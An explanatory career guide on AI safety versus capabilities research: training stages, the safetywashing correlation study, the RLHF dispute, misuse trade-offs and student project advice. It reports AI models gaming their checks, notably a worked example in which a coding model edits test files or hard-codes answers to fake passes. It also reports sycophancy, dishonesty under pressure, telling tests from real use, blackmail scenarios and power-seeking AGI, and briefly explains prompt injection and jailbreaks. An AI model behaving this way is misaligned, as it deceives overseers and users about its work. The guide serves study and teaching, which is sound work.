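# AI safety as a career for computer science students, and how it differs from AI capabilities work

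## What do people in AI safety and in AI capabilities each do?

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI capabilities work aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, employ people for both. Safety researchers also work in universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. Daily work in the two fields is similar, since most people in both write code, run experiments on machine learning models and read the results.

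Not everyone accepts defining AI safety by its purpose. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple version of this definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find it appealing but argue that it conflicts with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. The mostly peer-reviewed papers surveyed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cover a much wider range of problems than existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), which outsiders often assume is the field's only concern.

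### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a network of simple numerical units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Developers train the network by feeding it examples, measuring its errors and changing the weights to reduce the errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, divides development into stages that run from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

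To train a model, developers first gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and balance the topics. Capabilities staff test which mixture makes the model better at, say, mathematics, while safety staff look for documents that would teach it something dangerous and build filters to remove them.

In pre-training, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples. A text model learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Capabilities staff do most of the work at this stage because the main problems are designing the network and getting as much learning as possible out of each chip. The main safety decision is what to leave out of the data, which is settled before training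 starts.

Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then reward the main model for answers that the separate model rates highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers instead, which suits mathematics and code. Both safety and capabilities engineers use these methods. A capabilities engineer may reward correct programs, while a safety engineer rewards refusals to help with a cyberattack. It is not always clear whether a given piece of post-training is safety or capabilities work.

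Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Capabilities staff use them to see whether the last change helped. Safety staff test for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and for tendencies such as deceiving the user. The results of safety tests can change what a company does. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

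A deployed model is one part of a larger system. Capabilities staff write scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act on other computers. Safety staff add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and they monitor for abuse after release. Any of these safeguards will sometimes fail, so developers use several, from training through to monitoring. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth.

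### Capabilities work

Architecture is the design of the network. Most leading models are transformers, networks with an "attention" mechanism that picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. An architecture researcher might alter that mechanism to handle very long documents, train small versions of the old and new designs with the same amount of computation, and compare their errors. Data researchers run similar experiments, but they keep the network fixed and vary the training data. For example, they might train one small model on a mixture that is a tenth computer code and another on a mixture that is a third code, then test which reasons better.

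People who work on training efficiency try to reach the same performance for less money. One of their methods is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Infrastructure engineers keep the computing systems running. A single training run can use tens of thousands of chips, and some will break, so a typical task is to write software that saves the state of the run and restarts it within minutes of a failure.

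The remaining branch, reinforcement learning environments, has grown in importance. An environment is a setting in which a model practises a task and is graded automatically. To build one for programming, an engineer might take a real bug from an old software project, package it with the surrounding code, and add tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Bengio and colleagues find that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used. If so, a growing share of capabilities work now happens in post-training, where safety staff have always been busiest.

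### The 2016 agenda

The technical field of AI safety took shape in the mid-2010s, though warnings about machine intelligence are far older. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did the most to define the field. In the accompanying announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) criticized most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in machine learning research.

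"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Sometimes the designer specifies the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't include avoiding damage. This is called a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. This is called reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by satisfying the objective as written without doing what the designer intended.

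Sometimes the objective is right, but people don't have time to check often enough whether the system is meeting it. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones, but its owners cannot answer a question about every object on the floor. Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system well with a small amount of human judgement.

A system with a sound objective can still do harm because of how it learns. Safe exploration means that a cleaning robot, for example, can try new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that a system behaves sensibly in conditions that differ from its training, as when a robot trained in an office starts work on a factory floor.

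Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom into a technical research programme. The paper probably organised a movement that had already begun, since Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, a statistical study of the literature, date the rise in research activity from 2015, a year before it came out. The 2016 paper's lasting contribution was to give machine learning researchers problems they could experiment on without first taking a view on superintelligence.

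### Safety work today

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed transparency, security and the abuse of AI systems as related topics outside their own subject. AI safety has since come to include much of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, lead writers, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling running systems, and preparing society for failures. Newcomers are more likely to encounter the following labels, which overlap.

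In alignment, which is part of AI safety, researchers try to make a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. One problem they currently work on is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse whatever the user already believes. A researcher might write several hundred conversations in which the user states something false and harmful, count how often the model agrees, then retrain it and count again.

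Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to enter the field, cites a study of how the game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess. A typical task is to find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the king is under threat, then suppress it and see whether the program's moves change. If they do, the pattern probably helps determine the program's moves.

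Theory is the most mathematical branch of AI safety. Theorists try to state the properties a safe system should have and prove when a system would have them. For example, they might ask when a machine that is unsure of its user's goals would let the user switch it off. 80,000 Hours places most safety research on a spectrum from this kind of work to experiments on existing models, and notes that programming is central to all work at the experimental end.

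People who work on evaluation design the tests. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. They might give two groups of novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. Robustness researchers study whether a system still behaves well when its inputs are unfamiliar. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment that is still a good example of this work, in which researchers would train a speech recognition system on standard recordings, play it noisy and accented speech, and check whether it can tell that its transcriptions have become unreliable.

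Misuse prevention aims to stop people from using AI systems to do harm. This is hardest with open-weight models, which anybody can download and alter. A researcher might remove knowledge about weapons from such a model, then retrain it on a small set of documents, as an attacker would, to see how quickly the knowledge returns. Security work protects the system itself from attackers. For example, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may read a web page where somebody has hidden instructions to forward the user's private files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They can study it by planting such pages, recording how often the agent follows the instructions, and testing defences.

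AI safety overlaps with two neighbouring fields, AI ethics and AI security. Ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and on harms that AI systems already cause, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found this contrast in 3,550 papers, but also found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The two communities rarely mix; in the 6,442 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller analysed, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They compare safety to a checksum, which detects a message garbled by noise, and security to an authentication code, which detects one altered by an enemy. Under this strict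 division, misuse and prompt injection belong to security. Many safety teams still work on both, which makes sense because an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause the same crash as a software fault.

### Two engineers and one model

Suppose two engineers at the same company spend the same week working on the same model, which is in post-training. The model receives programming tasks, each with faulty code, a description of the fault and a set of automatic tests, and it earns a reward when the tests pass. On Monday it passes 60 per cent (300 of 500) of the tasks that the company reserves for measurement. Both engineers have the logs of every attempt, the same training code and the same number of chips.

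The capabilities engineer opens the 200 failures and finds that many involve faults spread over several files, of which the model repairs only one. By Wednesday the engineer has built a few hundred new practice tasks of that type. Training takes up Thursday, and on Friday the model scores 64 per cent. Colleagues can check the result by running the 500 tasks again.

The safety engineer reads the logs of the 300 passes, because a model can pass the tests without repairing anything. It can write a program that returns the exact answers the tests check for, or it can edit the test file. The engineer finds nine such false passes, then builds 50 new tasks that cannot be solved honestly but leave the test file editable. The model edits the file in 12 of them. On Friday the engineer hands over the logs, an estimate of how often the model cheats and a proposal for changing the reward. The week's work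 lowers Monday's score from 60 per cent to 58.2, because the nine false passes no longer count.

This is reward hacking, this time by a programming model instead of the imaginary robot. Amodei and colleagues had suggested deliberately planting loopholes, called trip wires, but recognised that a capable enough system might spot the trap, avoid it, and misbehave somewhere less obvious. That worry has become practical, as Bengio and colleagues report that it is now more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use.

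The capabilities engineer does not want a model that fakes its repairs, and may well be grateful for the nine cases. But the capabilities engineer read the logs to find out how the model could pass more tasks, while the safety engineer read them to find out whether a pass meant that the model had done the work. A score of 64 per cent settled the capabilities engineer's question for the week. Finding no cheating would not have settled the safety engineer's question, because the model might still cheat on tasks that nobody had tried.

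### Two asymmetries

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes two general differences between mainstream AI research and safety research, one in what researchers have to demonstrate and one in which part of a system's performance matters.

Capabilities researchers demonstrate that a system can do something, often with just a few successes, while safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying. This is demanding because even a long run of tests without a failure can't rule out rare failures. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is given by (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more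 people use leading AI systems every week. If each made one request a week, that rate would produce about two million failures a week. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, whereas attackers pick requests that nobody thought to test.

The other asymmetry is between average and worst-case performance. Mainstream researchers usually report a mean, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the average reward. A mean is a poor guide when a few rare events cause most of the harm, a situation statisticians call fat-tailed. For example, one coding agent might make a trivial mistake in one of every hundred tasks, while another makes a mistake in only one of every thousand but occasionally deletes a hospital's records. The second agent has the better average, but no hospital should want it. Navaie therefore considers the 0.1 per cent of cases that a system fails more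 informative than its benchmark score of 99.9 per cent. Aircraft certification similarly aims to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers this figure only as an analogy, because AI lacks the long accident records and well-understood failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

The asymmetries are independent of each other. A team can search hard for dangerous behaviour but report only how the model fared against the average attack, which is weak evidence of how it would fare against the strongest one. Another team can study worst cases but publish only the successes.

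The scheme is too flattering as a description of what safety researchers now do. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers read by one person are very thin evidence, but even at the upper end of the confidence interval, under 28 per cent of such papers would cite an independent check. The scheme may also be unfair to capabilities engineers. Casper and Mindermann name doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so even an engineer with no interest in safety as a field has commercial reasons to look for rare, expensive failures.

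## Can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

The two engineers who spent a week on the same model read its logs for different reasons, and those reasons were enough to tell their work apart. An outsider rarely knows the reasons. A student offered a project on making models "more reliable" cannot tell from the description whether it would reduce the risks from AI or mainly give a company a better product, and it might well do both.

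*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two are hard to tell apart because safety and capability are intertwined in AI. A more capable system has fewer random accidents, but it can do more damage if misused. Training a system to satisfy people may steer it away from some hazardous behaviour, but it also rewards intelligence, because people like intelligent assistants. Computer security has less of this problem, since few people would mistake a faster program for a more secure one.

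One proposed standard is differential progress, meaning progress that improves safety more than general ability. A new training technique would meet this standard if it raised the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 60 to 90 per cent and left its mathematics score unchanged. If it instead raised both the refusal rate and the mathematics score by five points, a company could still announce a safety advance, but it would be hard to argue that the balance between safety and ability had shifted.

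Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety, which need not be dishonest. Other researchers tend to accept a paper as safety work if a well-known safety team wrote it. Companies under public or regulatory pressure like to report any safety score that has gone up. Grant applicants describe their plans in the words they think the funder wants to read, and a student writing a first proposal will feel the same temptation.

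### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues, several of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wanted to use measurement rather than argument to decide which topics count as safety. For each safety benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), they computed a capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation across models between scores on the benchmark and a measure of general ability.

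The calculation starts from a table with a row for each of *m* models and a column for each of *b* capability benchmarks. A ten-point lead may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so Ren and colleagues rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1. The rescaled table is called *B*.

Next they reduce each row to a single number. Principal component analysis finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give a wider spread.) These weights are the first principal component, PC₁. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, the sum of the model's rescaled scores after each is multiplied by its matching weight. It resembles an average, except that benchmarks that agree with the others count for more. The weighting probably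 matters little. When a reader asked about it under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a short account of the same work by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), adamk replied that a plain average would probably give very similar results.

Finally, they rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, where a higher safety score always means a safer model, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from 1, when the two rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

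Take five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks. Rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on safety benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank on safety benchmark Y | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

On benchmark X, only models D and E have different ranks for safety and capability, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A model's capability therefore closely predicts its place in this safety ranking, and a company could expect to move up by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

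On benchmark Y, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which sum to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. If anything, the more capable models do slightly worse. A company that improved its score on Y would probably have done so without making its model more capable. But five models are far too few to be sure. Of the 120 ways to order them, 41 give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so chance alone would produce a correlation this low about a third of the time. Only five orderings give 0.9 or higher.

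### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues applied the method separately to 26 post-trained chat models and 27 base models. Their 12 capability benchmarks included school mathematics, medical examination questions, logic puzzles and common-sense reasoning. Among the chat models, the first principal component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in scores. This means that a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the rest, which is a good reason to speak of general ability.

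Ren and colleagues express correlations as percentages and count anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5 per cent. The following table gives their results for chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
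|---|---|---|
| Whether answers please people | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for scalable oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
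| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including two that researchers had used to test alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench poses 80 conversational questions and has a language model grade the answers, while Chatbot Arena lets the public vote between two anonymous models. A company could do well on either by building a more capable model.

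Some results were surprising. Work on misleading or altered text and work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) are both called adversarial robustness, and people justify them with similar arguments, but their correlations with capabilities are very different. In ethics, more capable models knew more about what was right but did not behave better. Ren and colleagues suggest that this gap between knowledge and propensity may be a pattern, but warn against relying on it without measuring. The strongly negative correlations for WMDP are less surprising, because it tests dangerous knowledge and scores ignorance as safe, so models that know more in general score worse.

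From these figures, adamk and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave highly correlated problems to capabilities researchers, who will solve them in their normal work, and concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. This is a sensible first filter, but a rank correlation reflects only the order of the models. If each more capable model makes dangerous mistakes slightly less often than the one before, the correlation will be perfect even if the best model is still far from safe enough to use in a hospital.

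### Results on later models

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Later studies use different models, benchmarks and measures of ability, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 table. Most still support the conclusion that more capable models are not reliably safer.

Honesty is a good example, because adamk and colleagues had asked for a benchmark that would separate it from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by pressuring models to contradict their own answers to neutral questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but less honest (−59.9 per cent).

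*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions when they work as agents. Its safety scores had a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 with general ability, which it measured using Elo ratings from LMArena, a site where the public votes on models' answers. About a year earlier, when the site was called Chatbot Arena, Ren and colleagues had analysed the same ratings as an alignment benchmark.

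Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, likewise use GPQA, one of the scalable oversight benchmarks in the table, to measure capability, combining it with a test of general knowledge. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to do better at customer service tasks (ρ = 0.60 across 20 models) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (ρ = −0.44 across 21). When Wang and colleagues extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. It is unclear from the data whether that change is real or due to chance.

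Earlier in the same study, a small sample gave a misleading result. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless and refusing harmful tasks (ρ = −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation disappeared (ρ = 0.02). They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

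The newest comparison, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), tests 15 models on human rights in everyday situations. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score by at least 0.54 points. It scored 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6 on capability but barely above it on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

But capable models do not have to be unsafe. In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on capability but ninth on an index of risky behaviour, while Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and was the safest model tested. Companies' differing efforts on safeguards probably explain part of this spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two models released six months apart, one of which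 took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check on the benchmarks themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability tests mostly did, but safety tests often did not. Several kinds of safety test, including tests of ethics and bias, agreed more with capability tests than with one another. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

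One of their examples is a version of BBQ, a test of social bias, that scores accuracy. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind in 2024 for reporting a similar part of BBQ as a safety metric.

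### What the correlation cannot show

A capabilities correlation compares finished models, which differ in their data, size, age and safeguards. It therefore does not show the effect of any particular technique, which somebody choosing a research project wants to know. A reader pointed out to adamk that more capable models usually come out later, when companies know more about safety, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on which models the researcher picks.

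Sometimes a safety score measures a company's filters rather than its model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores of 1.00. In both cases, the company's filters had blocked the prompts before they reached the model. The filters may protect customers very well, but the scores cannot be used to judge how either model would have behaved without them.

A high correlation is also an unreliable sign that something is not safety work, because successful safety research can produce one. adamk and colleagues write that the ideal safety technique would make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If somebody invents such a technique and every company adopts it, the correlation will rise. A student in 2026 can use the correlation to see that a problem no longer needs much attention, but not to determine whether safety researchers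 or capabilities researchers deserve the credit.

A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found defects in existing benchmarks. In R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and judge whether each one is unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. In AgentHarm, agents are told to carry out harmful tasks and a failed attempt counts as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The safest of the 18 models by that measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings in how the benchmarks define and measure risk.

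### The dispute over RLHF

People in the field have argued most about RLHF, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and frontier AI companies then built products with it.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published their results on InstructGPT, a family of models they made by applying RLHF to GPT-3. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 and produced less toxic text, although it was no less biased. This was progress on safety by the measures of the time. It was also the kind of result that capabilities teams aim for, because people who compared the answers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method.

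Two months later, Paul Christiano defended the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He had a good deal at stake, since he had eventually run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). His defence starts from the view that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve humans judging what AI systems do. Under such strategies, researchers have to learn how to train a system on human judgements before they can study what happens when those judgements are wrong.

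Christiano also thought that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far. He wrote that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* found this baffling because ChatGPT had just succeeded and, in the commenter's view, RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had advanced capabilities as much as an extra investment of about $10 billion.

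The $10 billion figure is one person's guess, and the comparison with GPT-3 is too simple, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series. Still, the commenter seems closer to the truth about how much RLHF mattered to the product. Few people had used GPT-3 for conversation, and training on human preferences did much to make its successor pleasant to talk to.

The better argument for Christiano is about counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Another participant in the same discussion thought RLHF would probably have been developed even if safety researchers had stayed away. The participant argued that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, led the team that built ChatGPT and would have done the same thing or something equally good. If that is right, safety researchers brought the commercial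 boom forward by months at most.

But if Schulman's team would have developed RLHF anyway, the world would also have got its safety benefits without the safety researchers' work, and they could have spent those years on problems that RLHF leaves unsolved, such as reward hacking. To justify the early work, its defenders need to show that safety researchers learned something from doing it themselves, or that they steered RLHF in a direction that a product team would not have taken. Both claims are plausible but hard to demonstrate.

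The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Christiano rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and says alignment research should address real alignment problems. Ren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their data on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Whether RLHF research is safety work depends on what the researcher rewards. Rewarding answers that users like is close to product development, while rewarding a model for disagreeing with a user who is wrong addresses sycophancy, a problem that got worse in 2024 as models became more capable and that users may not pay anyone to fix.

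### Interpretability

There is much less evidence on whether interpretability can be told apart from capabilities research. Ren and colleagues left it out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks to test. The argument for counting it as safety work is that a researcher who can see inside a model might catch deception that never shows in its answers, and that looking at a model does not by itself make it more capable. But what researchers learn about a model can also be used to improve it. An engineer who knew which pattern of activity in a chess program goes with a threatened king could look for positions where the king is threatened but the pattern doesn't appear, then train the program on them to make it a stronger player.

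A project's purpose and design matter more than whether it is labelled safety or capabilities research. A student might test whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity can identify when the model outputs a claim that it has marked as false elsewhere. This can be done on one fixed model, and success would not raise the model's scores on anything else. A project to find which parts of a network can be removed without hurting performance uses similar tools, but would most likely make the model cheaper to run.

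### When alignment makes misuse easier

Research that is clearly about alignment can still increase some risks. An aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want, and some of them want terrible things. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines what this means for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work.

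If such a system is misaligned, they argue, it may try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. But solving alignment would remove one obstacle to catastrophic misuse, because a would-be dictator cannot rely on a misaligned system to carry out a plan but could rely on an aligned one. Anybody who controlled an aligned system could have more power than any existing technology provides.

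Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma, and say its severity depends on the technique and on social conditions. They think researchers could in principle find alignment methods that do not make misuse easier, but that many current methods plausibly do. They recommend more work on robustness, on methods for controlling AI systems and especially on good governance. Their argument is about systems that do not exist yet, though they think a milder form of the trade-off may apply to current ones.

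*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) warns that alignment methods are already being used for censorship. Developers can stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb by filtering its training data, rewarding preferred answers and training it on written guidelines, and a government can use the same methods to stop it from discussing a massacre. The paper cites press reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It also describes how Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, whose tone changed soon afterwards.

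These cases show that governments and company owners use alignment methods for their own ends, but not that they needed published safety research to do so. A company that wants to sell a chatbot needs post-training anyway, and it can use the same method to train the model to refuse whatever it likes. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, but they ask for competition between models, better audits, public education and more thought from researchers about how others might use their work.

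For a student, the practical difference is between making a model obey and making it refuse to harm other people. The 2024 correlations suggest that companies get much of the obedience as a by-product of building better models, since scores on benchmarks for pleasing users rose with capability while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

### Questions to ask about a project

Suppose a supervisor offers a student a project to fine-tune an open-weight model to state how confident it is in each answer, so that users know which answers to check. The student will measure success with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A lower score is better.

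On the 2024 evidence, better models probably would not solve the problem anyway. Ren and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. Lower calibration error correlated only weakly with higher accuracy (20.1 per cent), and chat models were worse calibrated than base models. adamk and colleagues warn that such correlations change as models improve, so the student should repeat the measurement on a few current models before committing months to the project.

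The proposal has a serious flaw because the Brier score could improve for the wrong reason. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always claims 99 per cent confidence is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better (lower), at 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.098. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between Brier score and accuracy. A student who reported only the Brier score could make a model more accurate and believe that it had become more honest about its limits.

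Calibration error avoids this mistake, but the model that always says 60 per cent gets a perfect result even though its users learn nothing about which answers to check. The student should therefore also report whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

A student can check whether a fine-tuning technique changes safety more than ability by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning, on calibration and on a few ordinary capability benchmarks. If calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while accuracy rises from 60 to 61 per cent, nearly all of the effect is on calibration.

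*Who would do this work otherwise?* Customers dislike confident mistakes, so companies already have a reason to improve calibration on ordinary questions. They may have less reason to stop a model from backing down when a user insists, without giving any argument, that a correct answer is wrong, because backing down may leave the user happier. The student could make the project more valuable by measuring how far the model's stated confidence falls in those conversations and training it to keep its correct answer.

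The result would also help someone who wants to carry out a dangerous procedure, because they would know which of the model's instructions to trust. The risk from this project is small, but the student can reduce it by leaving dangerous procedures out of the training data and checking that the fine-tuned model still refuses the requests that the original refused.

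## Which routes lead from a computer science degree to safety work?

A student could do that calibration project with Python, a small open-weight model and a supervisor who can spare an hour a week. Most routes into safety work start with a project of about this size, because people who hire researchers want evidence that an applicant can finish one. The later steps depend on the job. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and direct a team, from contributors, who mainly carry out the research. The great majority of leads have a PhD. Many contributors are software engineers without one, and some later become leads, particularly at large companies where the two roles have blurred together.

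### What to learn first

Python is the first thing to learn because machine learning engineers use it more than any other language. The necessary mathematics is mostly taught in the first two years of university. It includes linear algebra, because a layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. It also includes calculus, because training uses derivatives to work out which way to change each weight, and probability, because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next word. 80,000 Hours considers the mathematics much less important than programming and basic, practical machine learning, which is good advice for experimental work but not for theory.

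The next step is deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers. Most beginners use PyTorch, a software library for building and training them. A common first exercise is to train a three-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and test it on digits it has not seen. This takes a few evenings and teaches students how to load data, measure errors and adjust weights. Thousands of people have done this exercise, so it will not impress an employer.

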